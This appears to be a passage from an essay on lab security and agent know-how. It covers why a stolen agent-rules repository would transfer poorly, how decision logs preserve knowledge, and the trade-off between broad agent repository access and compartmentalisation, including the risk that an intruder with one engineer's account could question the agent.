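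Someone who stole the repository would still have trouble using it. Lopopolo warns that the agent's independence depends heavily on that repository's structure and tools, and that other teams should not expect the same without a similar investment. A follower with a different system would have to rebuild it around the stolen one or pick out the parts that transfer, and choosing those parts takes some of the judgement it hoped to steal. The stolen rules would also go out of date. OpenAI's team needs a steady stream of new failures to keep its rules current.

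Writing know-how down partly protects the lab itself, because a decision log can preserve the reasons for a setting after the people who chose it have left. The lab depends less on any one employee and loses less knowledge when someone leaves.

The easiest way to make agents more useful is to let them see more, but this conflicts with the limits labs place on what teams can see of each other's work. A person who joins a secret project learns about that project, while an agent with access to the whole repository can answer questions about all of it. An intruder who takes over one engineer's account may therefore be able to question the agent without copying any files. The lab can reduce this risk by closing off parts of the repository, but agents without access then can't use what those parts contain.
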